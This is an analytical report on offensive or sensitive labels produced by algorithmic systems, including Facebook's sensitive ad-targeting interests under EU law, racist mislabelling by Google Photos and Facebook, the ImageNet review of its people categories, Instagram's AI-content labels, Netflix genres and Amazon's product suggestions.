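While the reporters found a handful of bad names, González Cabañas and colleagues tried to measure how many people Facebook had connected with sensitive subjects of any kind. Of the 2,092 interests that their panel judged sensitive, 58% concerned politics, 21% religion and 18% health, with sexuality and ethnicity making up most of the rest. They then used Facebook's advertising tool to find how many users in each European Union country had at least one of the 500 most popular of these interests. In January 2018, 73% of Facebook users across the Union did, or about 40% of the population.

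Some of the 2,092 interests are debatable, as the split votes suggest, so the researchers asked an expert at the Spanish data protection authority to review 20 that every panelist had called sensitive, including "Islam", "Communism" and "Suicide prevention". The expert agreed that all 20 were sensitive. Facebook had assigned at least one of them to 43% of its users in the European Union. In October 2017, a few weeks after Sandberg's letter, the researchers bought ads aimed at people by religion, politics and sexual orientation. The ads reached 26,458 people and cost €35.

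A year later the list had hardly changed. Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues found in *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019) that Facebook had removed 19 of the 2,092 interests by October 2018 and 25 by February 2019. The removed interests included "Islam", "Christianity" and "Communism". Facebook had announced in August 2018 that it was removing 5,000 targeting options, but very few of those can have been sensitive interests on this list. The share of European users with at least one of the interests was only about 1% lower than before the EU's new data protection law took effect in May 2018. Across 197 countries, 67% of users had at least one.

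These figures count the people Facebook associated with a subject, rightly or wrongly. Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, published in 2019, comes closer to checking whether Facebook assigned interests correctly. Pew directed 963 American users to the page where Facebook listed their interests and traits. Of these users, 74% had not known the list existed. 59% said the list reflected their interests very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said it did not. People judged their lists as a whole, so the survey doesn't give an error rate for individual interests. A person with 20 listed interests may call the list "somewhat accurate" when several are wrong.

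Pew also asked about political and "multicultural affinity" labels. Facebook had assigned a political leaning to about half of the users, and 27% of those called it inaccurate. Among self-described moderates, 36% did. Facebook had assigned a multicultural affinity, such as an interest in African American culture, to 21% of users. It maintained that this label reflected activity, not race, but 57% of those who had it said they belonged to the group it referred to. Advertisers could therefore use the label as a rough guide to ethnicity and exclude people who had it. In July 2018, Facebook had signed an agreement with Washington State's attorney general to stop advertisers from unlawfully excluding people by race, religion or sexual orientation.

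More accurate lists would remove only some of users' discomfort. Of the users who thought their list was inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it, but so were 48% of those who thought it was accurate.

### Whether an interest in a topic does any harm

Categories like these can reasonably be defended. People interested in Goebbels include historians, and people interested in pseudoscience include those who debunk it. Facebook had assigned the "pseudoscience" interest to The Markup's own reporter, possibly because he had been looking into conspiracy groups for his work. Facebook told Gizmodo that advertisers had mostly used "white genocide conspiracy theory" reasonably, and gave the example of a university lecture on conspiracy culture. It told the Los Angeles Times that advertisers had seldom used the Nazi categories, and that the few ads that did use them linked to historical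 content. Such categories would also help a charity reach people it wants to talk out of a conspiracy theory.

Facebook's account of who bought the ads may well be true, but outsiders could not check it because its public ad library did not then show which groups an ad had targeted. Past buyers also don't reliably predict future ones when anyone with a credit card can use the category. Kate Starbird, who studies online conspiracy theories at the University of Washington, told The Markup that people who believe one such theory are more likely to be convinced of others. The believers among the 78 million are therefore valuable to a seller of false cures, who would pay little to reach the sceptics as well.

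The defence seems strongest where the subject is broad and the people in the category run no risk. A museum can reach people interested in the Second World War without a category for Mengele, so deleting that category does little harm. But people can be at risk even when the topic Facebook links them with is respectable. Cuevas and colleagues looked at countries where gay people may face the death penalty and found that Facebook had given the interest "Homosexuality" to 2.1% of its users in Saudi Arabia, 2.4% in Nigeria and 12.3% in Afghanistan. Many of them were probably not gay, but they could still be in danger if the police or a relative identified them through an ad. One of the researchers had received an ad aimed at gay people, although he had never stated his sexual orientation on Facebook, and then found "Homosexuality" on his list of interests.

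### Meta's removals in 2022 and the move to automated targeting

In November 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, announced a much broader removal, covering thousands of ad-targeting options, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *Facebook plans to remove thousands of sensitive ad-targeting options* (2021). Chen (2021) told developers in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* that these options concerned causes, organisations and public figures related to health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. They included "Chemotherapy", "Jewish holidays" and "same-sex marriage". Most existing campaigns could keep using them until 17 March 2022.

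This was a different kind of name check from the earlier ones, because none of Chen's examples is offensive. Meta removed them for what they might reveal about people, though Chen wrote more cautiously that they related to "topics people may perceive as sensitive". She acknowledged that such options had helped charities find likely supporters, and wrote that the decision "was not easy".

Deleting the named interests left much of the targeting in place. More than three months after the change took effect, The Markup confirmed in *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* that "Hinduism", "Hispanic culture" and "young conservatives" had gone, but it found obvious substitutes for race, religion, health conditions and sexual orientation. When Meta announced the plan, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argued in *Facebook to Limit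 Ad Targeting for 'Sensitive' Characteristics* (2021) that it fell well short of ending the targeting of ads with personal data. That seems right, because the change took options away from advertisers, but Chen's notice contained no commitment to stop recording the likes and clicks from which software had inferred the interests.

Facebook's software can also choose an audience itself. In April 2020, a reporter for The Markup saw an ad for a hat that would supposedly protect his head from mobile phone radiation. Facebook said the manufacturer, Lambs, was trying to reach people interested in pseudoscience. Lambs' chief executive said the company had never selected that category and that Facebook had done the targeting independently. Meta has since made this a standard product, Advantage+ audience. Advertisers may suggest interests, and the software can look beyond them for people likely to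 respond.

Automated targeting makes reviewing category names less useful. If advertisers pick fewer categories, they will see fewer offensive names, and a reporter who types phrases into the search field will find less. But the software may still deliver an ad to much the same people as before because they responded to similar ads, even if no one has named the group. A reviewer would need to examine who received the ad.

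Facebook still cited topics when explaining its ads in November 2024. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, describes what one of its authors found that month when he looked up why Facebook had shown him an ad. The reasons included his age and location, the subjects of ads he had responded to, such as video games and clothing, and his activity on pages about music or travel. These topics are innocuous, but they suggest that software was still sorting his likes and clicks by subject.

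### What European law adds

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that took effect in May 2018, restricts the use of data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. A firm may process such data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. González Cabañas and colleagues doubted that liking a page or clicking an ad could count as explicit consent.

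Under three European Court of Justice rulings that *The EU Digital Services Act* describes, information that reveals a sensitive matter only indirectly can still fall under Article 9. In 2022 the court held that publishing the names of two partners can reveal their sexual orientation, if the names show their gender. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that recording visits to websites or apps that relate to a sensitive category amounts to processing sensitive data. In 2024 it applied similar reasoning to a pharmacy's online orders, which count as health data. These rulings make it harder for Facebook to argue that an interest in Judaism does not reveal anybody's religion.

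The Digital Services Act (DSA), a newer law on online platforms, is stricter about advertising. Its Article 26(3) forbids platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses the data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. The article has no exception for people who consent.

How much this forbids depends on the word "using". Suppose a social network records a user's visits to a page of kosher recipes. On a narrow reading, the network breaks the ban only if it lets advertisers target the user as "Jewish". On a broad reading, it also breaks the ban if it lets them target the user under the harmless heading "recipes", because the visits behind that heading suggest a religion. *The EU Digital Services Act* favours the broad reading. The law's preamble bans the use of sensitive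 data "including" through categories based on it, and that word would be pointless if the ban covered nothing else. If this is correct, Meta could not comply merely by deleting sensitive names from its menu.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers what people state about themselves. *The EU Digital Services Act* argues that if a man declares that he is gay and a firm targets him on that basis, the firm has arguably not "evaluated" him, so the ban on profiling would not apply, though the GDPR still would. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, reject this kind of argument because the definition of profiling depends on what a firm does with data, not on how it got the data. On the first view, the ban would cover Facebook's inferred interests but might miss categories copied from profiles, like those of 2017.

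None of these rules requires a person to read a new category before advertisers can use it. The nearest equivalents apply to whole systems. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before a firm begins processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Redesigning the ad-targeting system could qualify, but adding one interest to a list of many thousands almost certainly would not, even if it were named "white genocide conspiracy theory". Article 26(3) does not deal with offensive names as such either, and "pseudoscience" does not obviously fall under any heading in Article 9.

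The DSA also makes very large platforms pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested compliance with Article 26(3) in the first reports, published in late 2024. YouTube's auditors relied on an allowlist, which gave advertisers no option to select sensitive data. TikTok's auditors tested whether the system blocked ads that used forbidden keywords. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors noted that whoever controlled the data in an advertiser's campaign was contractually responsible for it.

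The last of these is the weakest test, because a contract can assign blame for data that an advertiser supplies, but Meta's own software infers the interests. The allowlist is better, but it checks only the names of the options. Solarova and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether permitted options select nearly the same people as forbidden ones would. They read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than those versions describe.

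*The DSA's Blind Spot* shows how to test ad targeting directly, though it studied TikTok and a related rule that bans profiled ads to minors. The researchers ran a sock-puppet audit, in which simulated accounts behave like users and record what the platform shows them. They paired three accounts posing as minors with three posing as adults with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over 10 days. The ads TikTok sold showed no sign of profiling in the minors' accounts. Promotional videos that TikTok wasn't paid for, such as influencers' sponsored posts, did match the minors' interests, but the law doesn't count these as advertisements. Three pairs is a small sample, but auditors could use the same design to test whether accounts that visit pages about an illness or a religion start to receive related ads.

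Outsiders can also look for misuse in the ad archives that the DSA requires of very large platforms. Each platform must publish a searchable record of its ads from at least the past year, with the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. This fills the gap that The Markup encountered in 2020. If a platform removes an ad for breaking the rules, it must hide the content and the advertiser's name but still disclose the targeting criteria. The archive includes only ads that have run, so a category can be available to advertisers for years without appearing there.

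Regulators had acted against Facebook under national laws before either of these took effect. According to Cuevas and colleagues, the French data protection authority fined it €150,000 in May 2017, partly for collecting sensitive data without explicit consent, and the Spanish authority fined it €1.2 million that September. The Spanish fine equals less than 15 minutes of Facebook's 2018 advertising revenue. The best-known DSA case about sensitive targeting concerns LinkedIn. In 2024, campaign groups complained to the European Commission that advertisers could target LinkedIn users by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which might reveal their politics or religion. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and the company withdrew the option in Europe that June.

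## Labels applied to photographs and videos of people

Photo services guess what a picture shows, much as Facebook guessed what people liked. The person in the picture may be the first to read the label.

The software that makes these guesses, an image classifier, often works from a fixed list of labels. Its makers train it on photographs that people have labelled. It then scores each new picture against every label on the list, often from 0 to 1, according to how closely the picture resembles the training photographs with that label. The service shows the labels that score above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a picture that scores 0.95 for "beach", 0.85 for "dog" and 0.30 for "horse" will appear under "beach" and "dog".

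A higher threshold gives fewer wrong labels but also fewer right ones, and engineers can set a different threshold for each label. The scores don't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Mistaking a husky for a wolf and mistaking a man for a gorilla each count as one error, unless the engineers penalize one more heavily.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. At the end of June a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". "My friend's not a gorilla," he wrote on Twitter, in a post archived by the AI Incident Database (2018), a collection of reports about AI failures. A label that is harmless on a picture of an animal repeats a very old racist insult when it is applied to a Black person. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

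Two former Google employees later told The New York Times that the failure occurred because the company had trained the classifier on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the app before its release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

The number of testers may have mattered less than whose pictures they tried. Suppose the classifier made this mistake in one of every 1,000 photographs of dark-skinned people. If employees tried 10,000 photographs and only 3% showed dark-skinned people, they would have had 300 relevant pictures and a 26% chance of finding the mistake. If all 10,000 had shown dark-skinned people, they would almost certainly have found it.

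In January 2018 Wired tested Google Photos with 40,000 images that included many animals. Searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, although the app could find baboons. In 2023 The New York Times tested it with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, monkeys or baboons, so the block had apparently widened. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm."

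That confirmation is important because a failed search alone doesn't show that a company blocked a label. Microsoft's OneDrive found none of the animals that The New York Times searched for, which looks more like weak software than a deliberate block. Apple's photo app recognised other animals but missed most primates. It did return a result for "gorilla" when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, but it is fairly safe to infer that it blocked primate labels deliberately.

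Google has since changed Photos search to accept descriptions in everyday language as well as keywords. It is unclear whether the block is still in place. If the new search compares descriptions directly with the pictures, Google would have to refuse certain searches as well as delete the word from its list of labels.

### Facebook's "Primates" prompt

In September 2021 Ryan Mac reported in The New York Times that Facebook had made a similar mistake with a video. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had posted the video in June 2020. It showed Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers, and Facebook asked people who had watched it whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". A former Facebook employee, Darci Groves, received a screenshot from a friend and posted it in a feedback forum for current and former staff. Facebook apologised and switched off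 the feature that had produced the question.

Recommendation software commonly assigns topics to videos to find similar ones, and viewers need never see these topics. The wording of Facebook's question suggests a template with a blank for the topic. If so, once software had assigned the video the topic "Primates", it could complete the question without anyone reading the result. If the topic had stayed hidden, the mistake might only have caused a chimpanzee video to appear after a news clip, but showing it to viewers in a question made it a racist insult.

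A firm should review its labels again whenever it finds a new use for them, because an error rate that is tolerable for choosing the next video may be far too high for text that viewers read. Facebook could also have limited the question to approved topics such as cooking or football, where a mistake would only look silly. Switching off the question hid the label, but would not by itself have stopped the software from labelling videos of Black men "Primates".

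The case also illustrates how much a firm has to block. If Facebook had copied Google's first fix and removed only "gorilla", viewers could still have seen "Primates", because it is a broader category in the same taxonomy. "Apes" and "animals" would be just as insulting. (Humans are primates, so a zoologist could call the label correct, which is one more reason not to judge labels by accuracy alone.)

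### Blocking a label or repairing the classifier

Blocking a label has the same effect as setting its threshold too high for any picture to reach. It works immediately, even if the classifier is poor, and users of a photo album lose little, although The New York Times found an iPhone owner who had complained in 2019 that the software couldn't find monkeys. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need the label and that the harm from a mistake outweighs its benefit.

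The size of the service strengthens her argument. Google says that nearly half a billion people use search in Photos every month. If, for illustration, each of them kept 2,000 pictures, they would have about a trillion in total, and one such mistake per billion pictures would still produce about 1,000 insulting labels. It would also be very hard to prove that a repaired classifier was that reliable. By the rule of three, Google would have to check 3 billion relevant pictures without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

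Repair can cause other problems, because a firm needs more photographs of dark-skinned people and may collect them improperly. In 2019, Google contractors collecting images of dark-skinned people's faces for a facial-recognition feature on Android phones reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

However, blocking a label hides the classifier's confusion without removing it, so similar mistakes may appear under labels that nobody has thought to block. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how anyone could trust the same software for other purposes. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* suggests that this worry is reasonable. Google responded to the findings by saying that a model may learn or even amplify biases in its data.

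Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at the company then. Blocking the label "animal" would have been a poor remedy because the camera needs it to tell owners whether a visitor or a fox is at the door. Google reportedly fixed the problem before customers had access to the product. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but it is the clearest example here of a successful pre-release check on how labels are assigned.

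One compromise would be to withhold animal labels only from pictures in which other software detects a person, so that users could find their zoo photographs again. But the person detector may fail on the same people as the classifier. Yang and colleagues chose not to use face detectors in part of their work on the ImageNet photographs, because a detector that worked well only for some groups would have skewed their results.

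Google's block still seems defensible for a photo album years later, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the classifier has improved. When The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a picture, Lens displayed photographs of other gorillas but did not name the animal. This is good evidence that Google's software could recognise a gorilla, but it does not show how often the software would mistake a person for one.

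### The review of ImageNet's categories of people

The best documented review of a whole list of labels for people concerns ImageNet, a research dataset rather than a consumer product. Its category names came from WordNet, which is in effect a dictionary and so has good reason to include slurs. In 2009 ImageNet's creators removed every category that WordNet's definitions marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur", but some offensive names were not marked and stayed in.

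Paid online workers looked through candidate pictures from search engines and picked out the ones that fitted each category name. This checked whether each picture belonged in its category, but people who are asked whether a picture shows something tend to say yes. Search engines also favour distinctive pictures. A search for Bahamians may return people in traditional costume, and once workers approve these pictures, a classifier can learn to associate being Bahamian with the costume.

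In September 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford invited the public to upload photographs of themselves to ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled them using a classifier trained on ImageNet's categories of people. It labelled a smiling young African American man a "wrongdoer" and "offender", and a journalist of Asian descent received a racial slur. A photograph of a face cannot show that somebody has committed an offence, but the classifier could only assign labels from its training categories, which included "offender".

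ImageNet Roulette was good evidence about the list of categories but weak evidence about products in use, because most researchers work with a subset of ImageNet that has 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Yang and colleagues began their review in autumn 2018 and submitted their paper in August 2019, the month before ImageNet Roulette became widely known, so the website did not prompt their review.

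The twelve graduate students who carried out the name check came from four countries and included men and women of several racial groups. Each was given a spreadsheet of names and definitions and marked each name 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. The sensitive names included some that classify people by sex or ethnicity, such as "Woman" and "Asian", and some that readers would not want applied to themselves, such as "thief" and "underling".

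The students were told to read each definition, because "lightweight" is safe when it means a wrestler and unsafe when it means someone of little significance. If they were unsure, they were to reject the name. The spreadsheet started with a 0 beside every name, so any name a student skipped stayed rejected, as on an allowlist.

The researchers then asked which of the 1,239 safe names described something visible. They used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Online workers rated each name from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). To test the workers, the researchers included twenty names with obvious answers, such as "nurse" and "agnostic", and discarded all ratings from workers who did badly on them. They kept collecting ratings for a name until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average so far, which took 8.8 ratings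 on average. Names with an average rating of at least 4 passed.

| Result | Categories | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | slurs, "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | "vegetarian", "hobbyist", "bookworm" |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | "gymnast", "beekeeper", "cashier" |

About 6% of the categories survived both steps. That may still be too many, because a word can be easy to picture without being recognisable in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, perhaps because raters thought of their own daughters, but nothing in a picture of a woman shows whose daughter she is. Unfamiliarity also lowered scores. "Cotter", a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. The researchers wondered whether "bridegroom" should stay, because the pictures contained so many cultural assumptions.

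An ordinary accuracy test would have missed some of the bad categories. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories and tested it on 200 pictures from each. It was right 63.8% of the time for names that were easy to picture and 53.0% for the rest, a smaller gap than one might expect. It scored 89% for "Ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. Search engines had returned many pictures of ancient artefacts and workers had approved them, so the classifier had learned to recognise artefacts, which is marked correct when the test labels come from the same faulty collection.

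The surviving categories also had too few pictures of people with dark skin. Workers recorded the apparent skin colour of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 of these categories. On average, only 6.2% of a category's pictures showed people with dark skin, but for "rapper" the figure was 66.4%. A classifier trained on these pictures would have few examples of dark-skinned people, many of them in stereotyped roles. The former Google employees had blamed the gorilla labels on a similar shortage.

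This review could not have prevented those labels. "Gorilla" would pass both tests because it is an inoffensive word for an animal that anyone can picture. The students also read only the names meant for people.

### Instagram's "AI Content" label

A label can also be wrong about how a picture was made. In September 2026 The Verge reported that Instagram was putting an "AI Content" label on photographs that people had edited with conventional tools. According to a summary of the report, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), one apparent trigger was the background remover in the design program Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. The label's wording is inoffensive, but on a genuine photograph it suggests that the photographer faked it.

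Something similar had happened in 2024, when Instagram's label read "Made with AI". PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows a street scene in Istanbul that Instagram labelled after someone removed a speck of dust with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. The photographer Peter Yan publicly asked the head of Instagram why the platform had labelled a picture of Mount Fuji.

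Labels on photographs and videos can be wrong even when the software reads the evidence correctly. Image generators and editing programs may attach a machine-readable mark to a file, which a platform can check when someone uploads it. If the mark records only that a person used an AI tool, the platform can't tell whether the tool removed a speck or generated a mountain. Meta distinguishes between the two, according to one of its help pages. Pictures only modified with AI carry no label on the post itself, so viewers have to open a menu to find the information.

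The complaints in 2026 suggest that Instagram does not always separate these cases. gen-ai.news suggests the software may be reacting to data in the file or to traces of processing, but says the cause is not yet clear. The word "AI" may be part of the problem, because background removers commonly use machine learning to find a person's outline without generating new imagery. Meta and a photographer could honestly disagree about whether the label applies to such a photo.

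The scale of the problem is unknown. Another summary, AInauten's *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)*, shows that the examples come from users. People with correctly labelled pictures have little reason to write in. Meta does not appear to have published an error rate for the label or any test it ran before release. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts how often users saw or clicked the earlier "AI info" label during 29 days in October 2024, but not how often the label was correct. It describes the company's methodology as "still evolving".

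Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram and four other platforms, which labelled them inconsistently. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reported better results when the test was repeated in March 2026. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, but gaps remained elsewhere, including one involving images on Instagram from Meta's own generator.

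An auditor could just as easily measure how often genuine photographs are wrongly labeled as AI-generated, by posting some, including a few edited with conventional tools, and counting the labels. Even a low error rate can make a large share of the labels wrong if few of the pictures are AI-generated. Suppose that 1% of the pictures on a service are AI-generated, and that the software labels 80% of those correctly and 1% of the rest wrongly. Of every 10,000 pictures, it would label 80 correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than half of the labels would be wrong. If 10% of the pictures were AI-generated, about a tenth of the labels would be wrong.

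Labelling mistakes began to have more serious consequences on 2 December 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts that their creators have not labelled. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new audiences, although pictures with minimal edits need no label, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Instagram acknowledged that "our systems may not always get this right".

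Creators whose work is no longer recommended can ask for a review or declare that they used AI. If declaring is quicker than waiting for a review, a photographer with a genuine picture has a reason to say falsely that they used AI. If Meta counts these false declarations as confirmed detections, its software will seem more accurate than it is.

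## Groupings made by recommender systems at Netflix and Amazon

Labels usually do less harm when they describe films instead of people. In 2014 Netflix had genres whose names included "satanic" and "stoner", words that would insult most people if applied to them but may describe a film fairly. Netflix staff also controlled the tags, and software only combined them. Amazon's software groups products without naming the groups, so reviewers have no labels to approve.

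### Netflix's genre grammar

The journalist Alexis Madrigal learned from a friend that Netflix numbered its genre pages in sequence, so he wrote a script to go through the numbers and copy each genre's name. After more than 20 hours it had collected 76,897 names, according to NHPR's *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul* (2014), a radio version of his investigation for The Atlantic. Newser, a news digest, adds that the system had more than 90,000 possible genres, but only these 76,897 had any content.

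Todd Yellin, a Netflix executive, had started the project about seven years earlier. He hired aspiring screenwriters to watch films and rate how romantic, gory or quirky each one was, and how fully its plot was resolved. The University of Waterloo's *Netflix, Algorithms, and Hard Working Humans*, a commentary on Madrigal's article, mentions the 36-page document used to train them.

Software then joined the tags into names. Madrigal worked out the usual order: region, adjectives, noun genre, source material, setting, period, subject and suitable ages. Most names fill only a few of these positions. In "Canadian Independent Road Trip Movies", "Canadian" is the region, "Independent" the adjective and "Road Trip Movies" the noun genre. Whether the software created a genre depended partly on how many films had all of its tags.

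The order of terms in the formula is an outsider's approximation, and some labels don't fit it. In "Romantic Indian Crime Dramas", the adjective comes before the region, and "Violent Action Thrillers Starring Bruce Willis" includes an actor, which the formula has no place for.

This design makes names much easier to check. The word "romantic" appeared in 5,272 genres, so a reviewer who approved it once had checked that word in about 7% of the list. It also helped that Netflix's software created a genre only if enough films fitted it, whereas Solid Gold Bomb's script would print any combination of words on a T-shirt. Reading all 76,897 finished names was feasible too, since at ten seconds each it would take one person about 27 working days.

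### Why Raymond Burr had the most genres

Madrigal counted how many genres named each actor. Raymond Burr, the star of the 1950s television series *Perry Mason*, came first, and Yellin could not explain why. Bruce Willis came second with 17, and Burr's co-star Barbara Hale came seventh. The director named in the most genres was Christian I. Nyby II, who had made several *Perry Mason* television films in the 1980s.

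All three worked on *Perry Mason*, so the most likely explanation is that their films resemble one another. Suppose 20 films starring Burr share the same five adjectives, and a genre name can include one or two of them. Those films would fill five genres named with one adjective and ten named with two, each ending in "Starring Raymond Burr". An actor whose 20 films were more varied would fill fewer genres, because fewer combinations of adjectives would have enough films to form one.

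Only the number of Burr genres was odd, and noticing it required counting genres across the whole list. Checking names or assignments would not have found it, because every word was acceptable and the films presumably belonged where the software put them. Yellin called such results "ghosts in the machine" and said that Netflix sometimes regarded them as a bug and sometimes as a feature. He could be relaxed about them because a surplus of courtroom dramas does no harm.

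Derschowitz (2025), in *The Story Behind Netflix's Secret Category Codes*, puts the number of Netflix category codes at more than 36,000. This is under half of Madrigal's total, though the two figures may cover different things. Netflix staff also invent genres themselves. One employee created "Action with a Side of Romance" after a conversation about a spy series. Another created "Twisted Christmas" to give *Die Hard* a category at Christmas.

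### Amazon's "Frequently bought together"

Amazon's product pages suggest other items under the heading "Frequently bought together". The heading is the same on every page, so Amazon needs to approve it only once. The products vary, and software picks them based on what customers tend to put in the same basket.

A simple version of the method compares how often people buy two products together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that out of a million orders, 1,000 include product A and 2,000 include product B. If the purchases were unrelated, about two orders would include both. If 50 do, the software can infer a connection and suggest B to people looking at A. Amazon's own formula is surely more complicated, but any method of this kind shows which products people buy together, not why. When few people buy a product, a small group with an unusual purpose can determine what appears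 beside it.

In September 2017, four days after ProPublica's report on Facebook, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that Amazon was suggesting combinations of products that could make a bomb. A home-made device had gone off on the London Underground days before. Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017) reports that the suggestions also appeared under "Customers who bought this also bought". Amazon said it was reviewing its website. It added that it sold only products that complied with British law and would help the police if they needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

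The report arguably made the suggestions sound more sinister than they were. The Independent's *Build your own bomb* noted that the products were simple and widely available in shops. People with a legal hobby, such as amateur chemistry or fireworks, could have bought enough of them together to produce the pattern. The suggestions are therefore not good evidence that bombers had been shopping on Amazon, though they could still have saved an inexperienced bomber some research.

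Amazon's point about British law did not answer this concern, because products that are each legal and useful can be dangerous in combination. Similarly, "jungle gym" was a harmless tag until Flickr applied it to a photo of a concentration camp. Reviewers could not check every combination, because a shop with a million products has about 500 billion pairs. They could limit their checks to the pairs that customers see, but they would need to know some chemistry, and the pairs change as people buy. It would be easier to keep a list of risky products and never suggest anything beside them. Customers could still buy the products, and hobbyists would lose only the convenience of the suggestions.

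### Lawsuits over a toxic chemical

The same feature has since come up in lawsuits over suicides. Since 2022, 28 families have filed at least 10 lawsuits against Amazon over relatives who died after taking a toxic chemical sold on its website, according to Halverson (2026) in the Seattle Times. The families allege, among other things, that Amazon's software suggested related products beside the chemical, including one that online suicide forums recommended.

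On 19 February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the families could sue for negligence. A lower court had dismissed the case because it considered suicide a "superseding cause", a later act that relieves the seller of responsibility. Justice Steven González went further in a separate opinion, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He gave particular weight to the allegation about the suggestions because, if it is true, Amazon did more than keep selling a product after being warned about its misuse. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune says Amazon disagreed with the ruling.

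Three weeks later the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, revived a similar case, *McCarthy v. Amazon*. Amazon had argued that a seller could be liable under Washington's product liability law only if the product was defective. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Litigate Case Over Teen Suicide Substance Sales* (2026) reports that the court rejected that argument. The court's decision sets no precedent. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the allegations are true, so neither settles whether Amazon was negligent or whether its suggestions contributed to any death.

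Amazon's knowledge is likely to be an important part of the dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's brief in the Washington case (EPIC, 2025) cited the Channel 4 News report. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) explains the brief's argument that Amazon tracks its customers too closely to plausibly claim it could not know when vulnerable people were looking at such products. Whatever Amazon knew about individuals, it had learned from the 2017 report that purchase patterns could produce dangerous suggestions. If earlier customers with the same intention created the pattern in these cases, the software was recommending their choices to other vulnerable people. The hobbyist defence is also weaker here because the families say that people had warned Amazon about this particular chemical.

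### Titles written by language models

Since 2025, media and shopping companies have described using language models to write titles and explanations for recommendations. They have a commercial reason to do so. In autumn 2025, the music streaming service Deezer tested model-written playlist titles on millions of users. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proportion who played a recommended playlist at least once rose by 24.9%, although only the titles had changed. *CARTS* (2025) reports that model-written titles for rows of products on a shopping site raised the rate at which customers added items to their carts by 6.28%.

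Deezer makes millions of personal playlists a day, but it draws them from about 5,000 groups of similar artists, so the model only has to write titles for the groups. The model uses Deezer's own tags for genre, mood, country and decade, along with words from the titles of users' playlists. Those words were written by users, like the profile entries that Facebook copied, but Deezer cleans them first and tells the model not to write anything offensive. A title can have at most 16 characters. Writing five candidates for every group takes under 15 minutes and costs about one dollar.

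Before launch, professional editors assessed whether the titles followed the rules and described the music faithfully. A language model also graded the titles, giving them an average of 7.7 out of 10. Deezer then launched in English, French and Portuguese but held back German and Spanish because the titles in those languages were not good enough. This is one of the few documented cases in which a pre-release review kept part of a product from launching.

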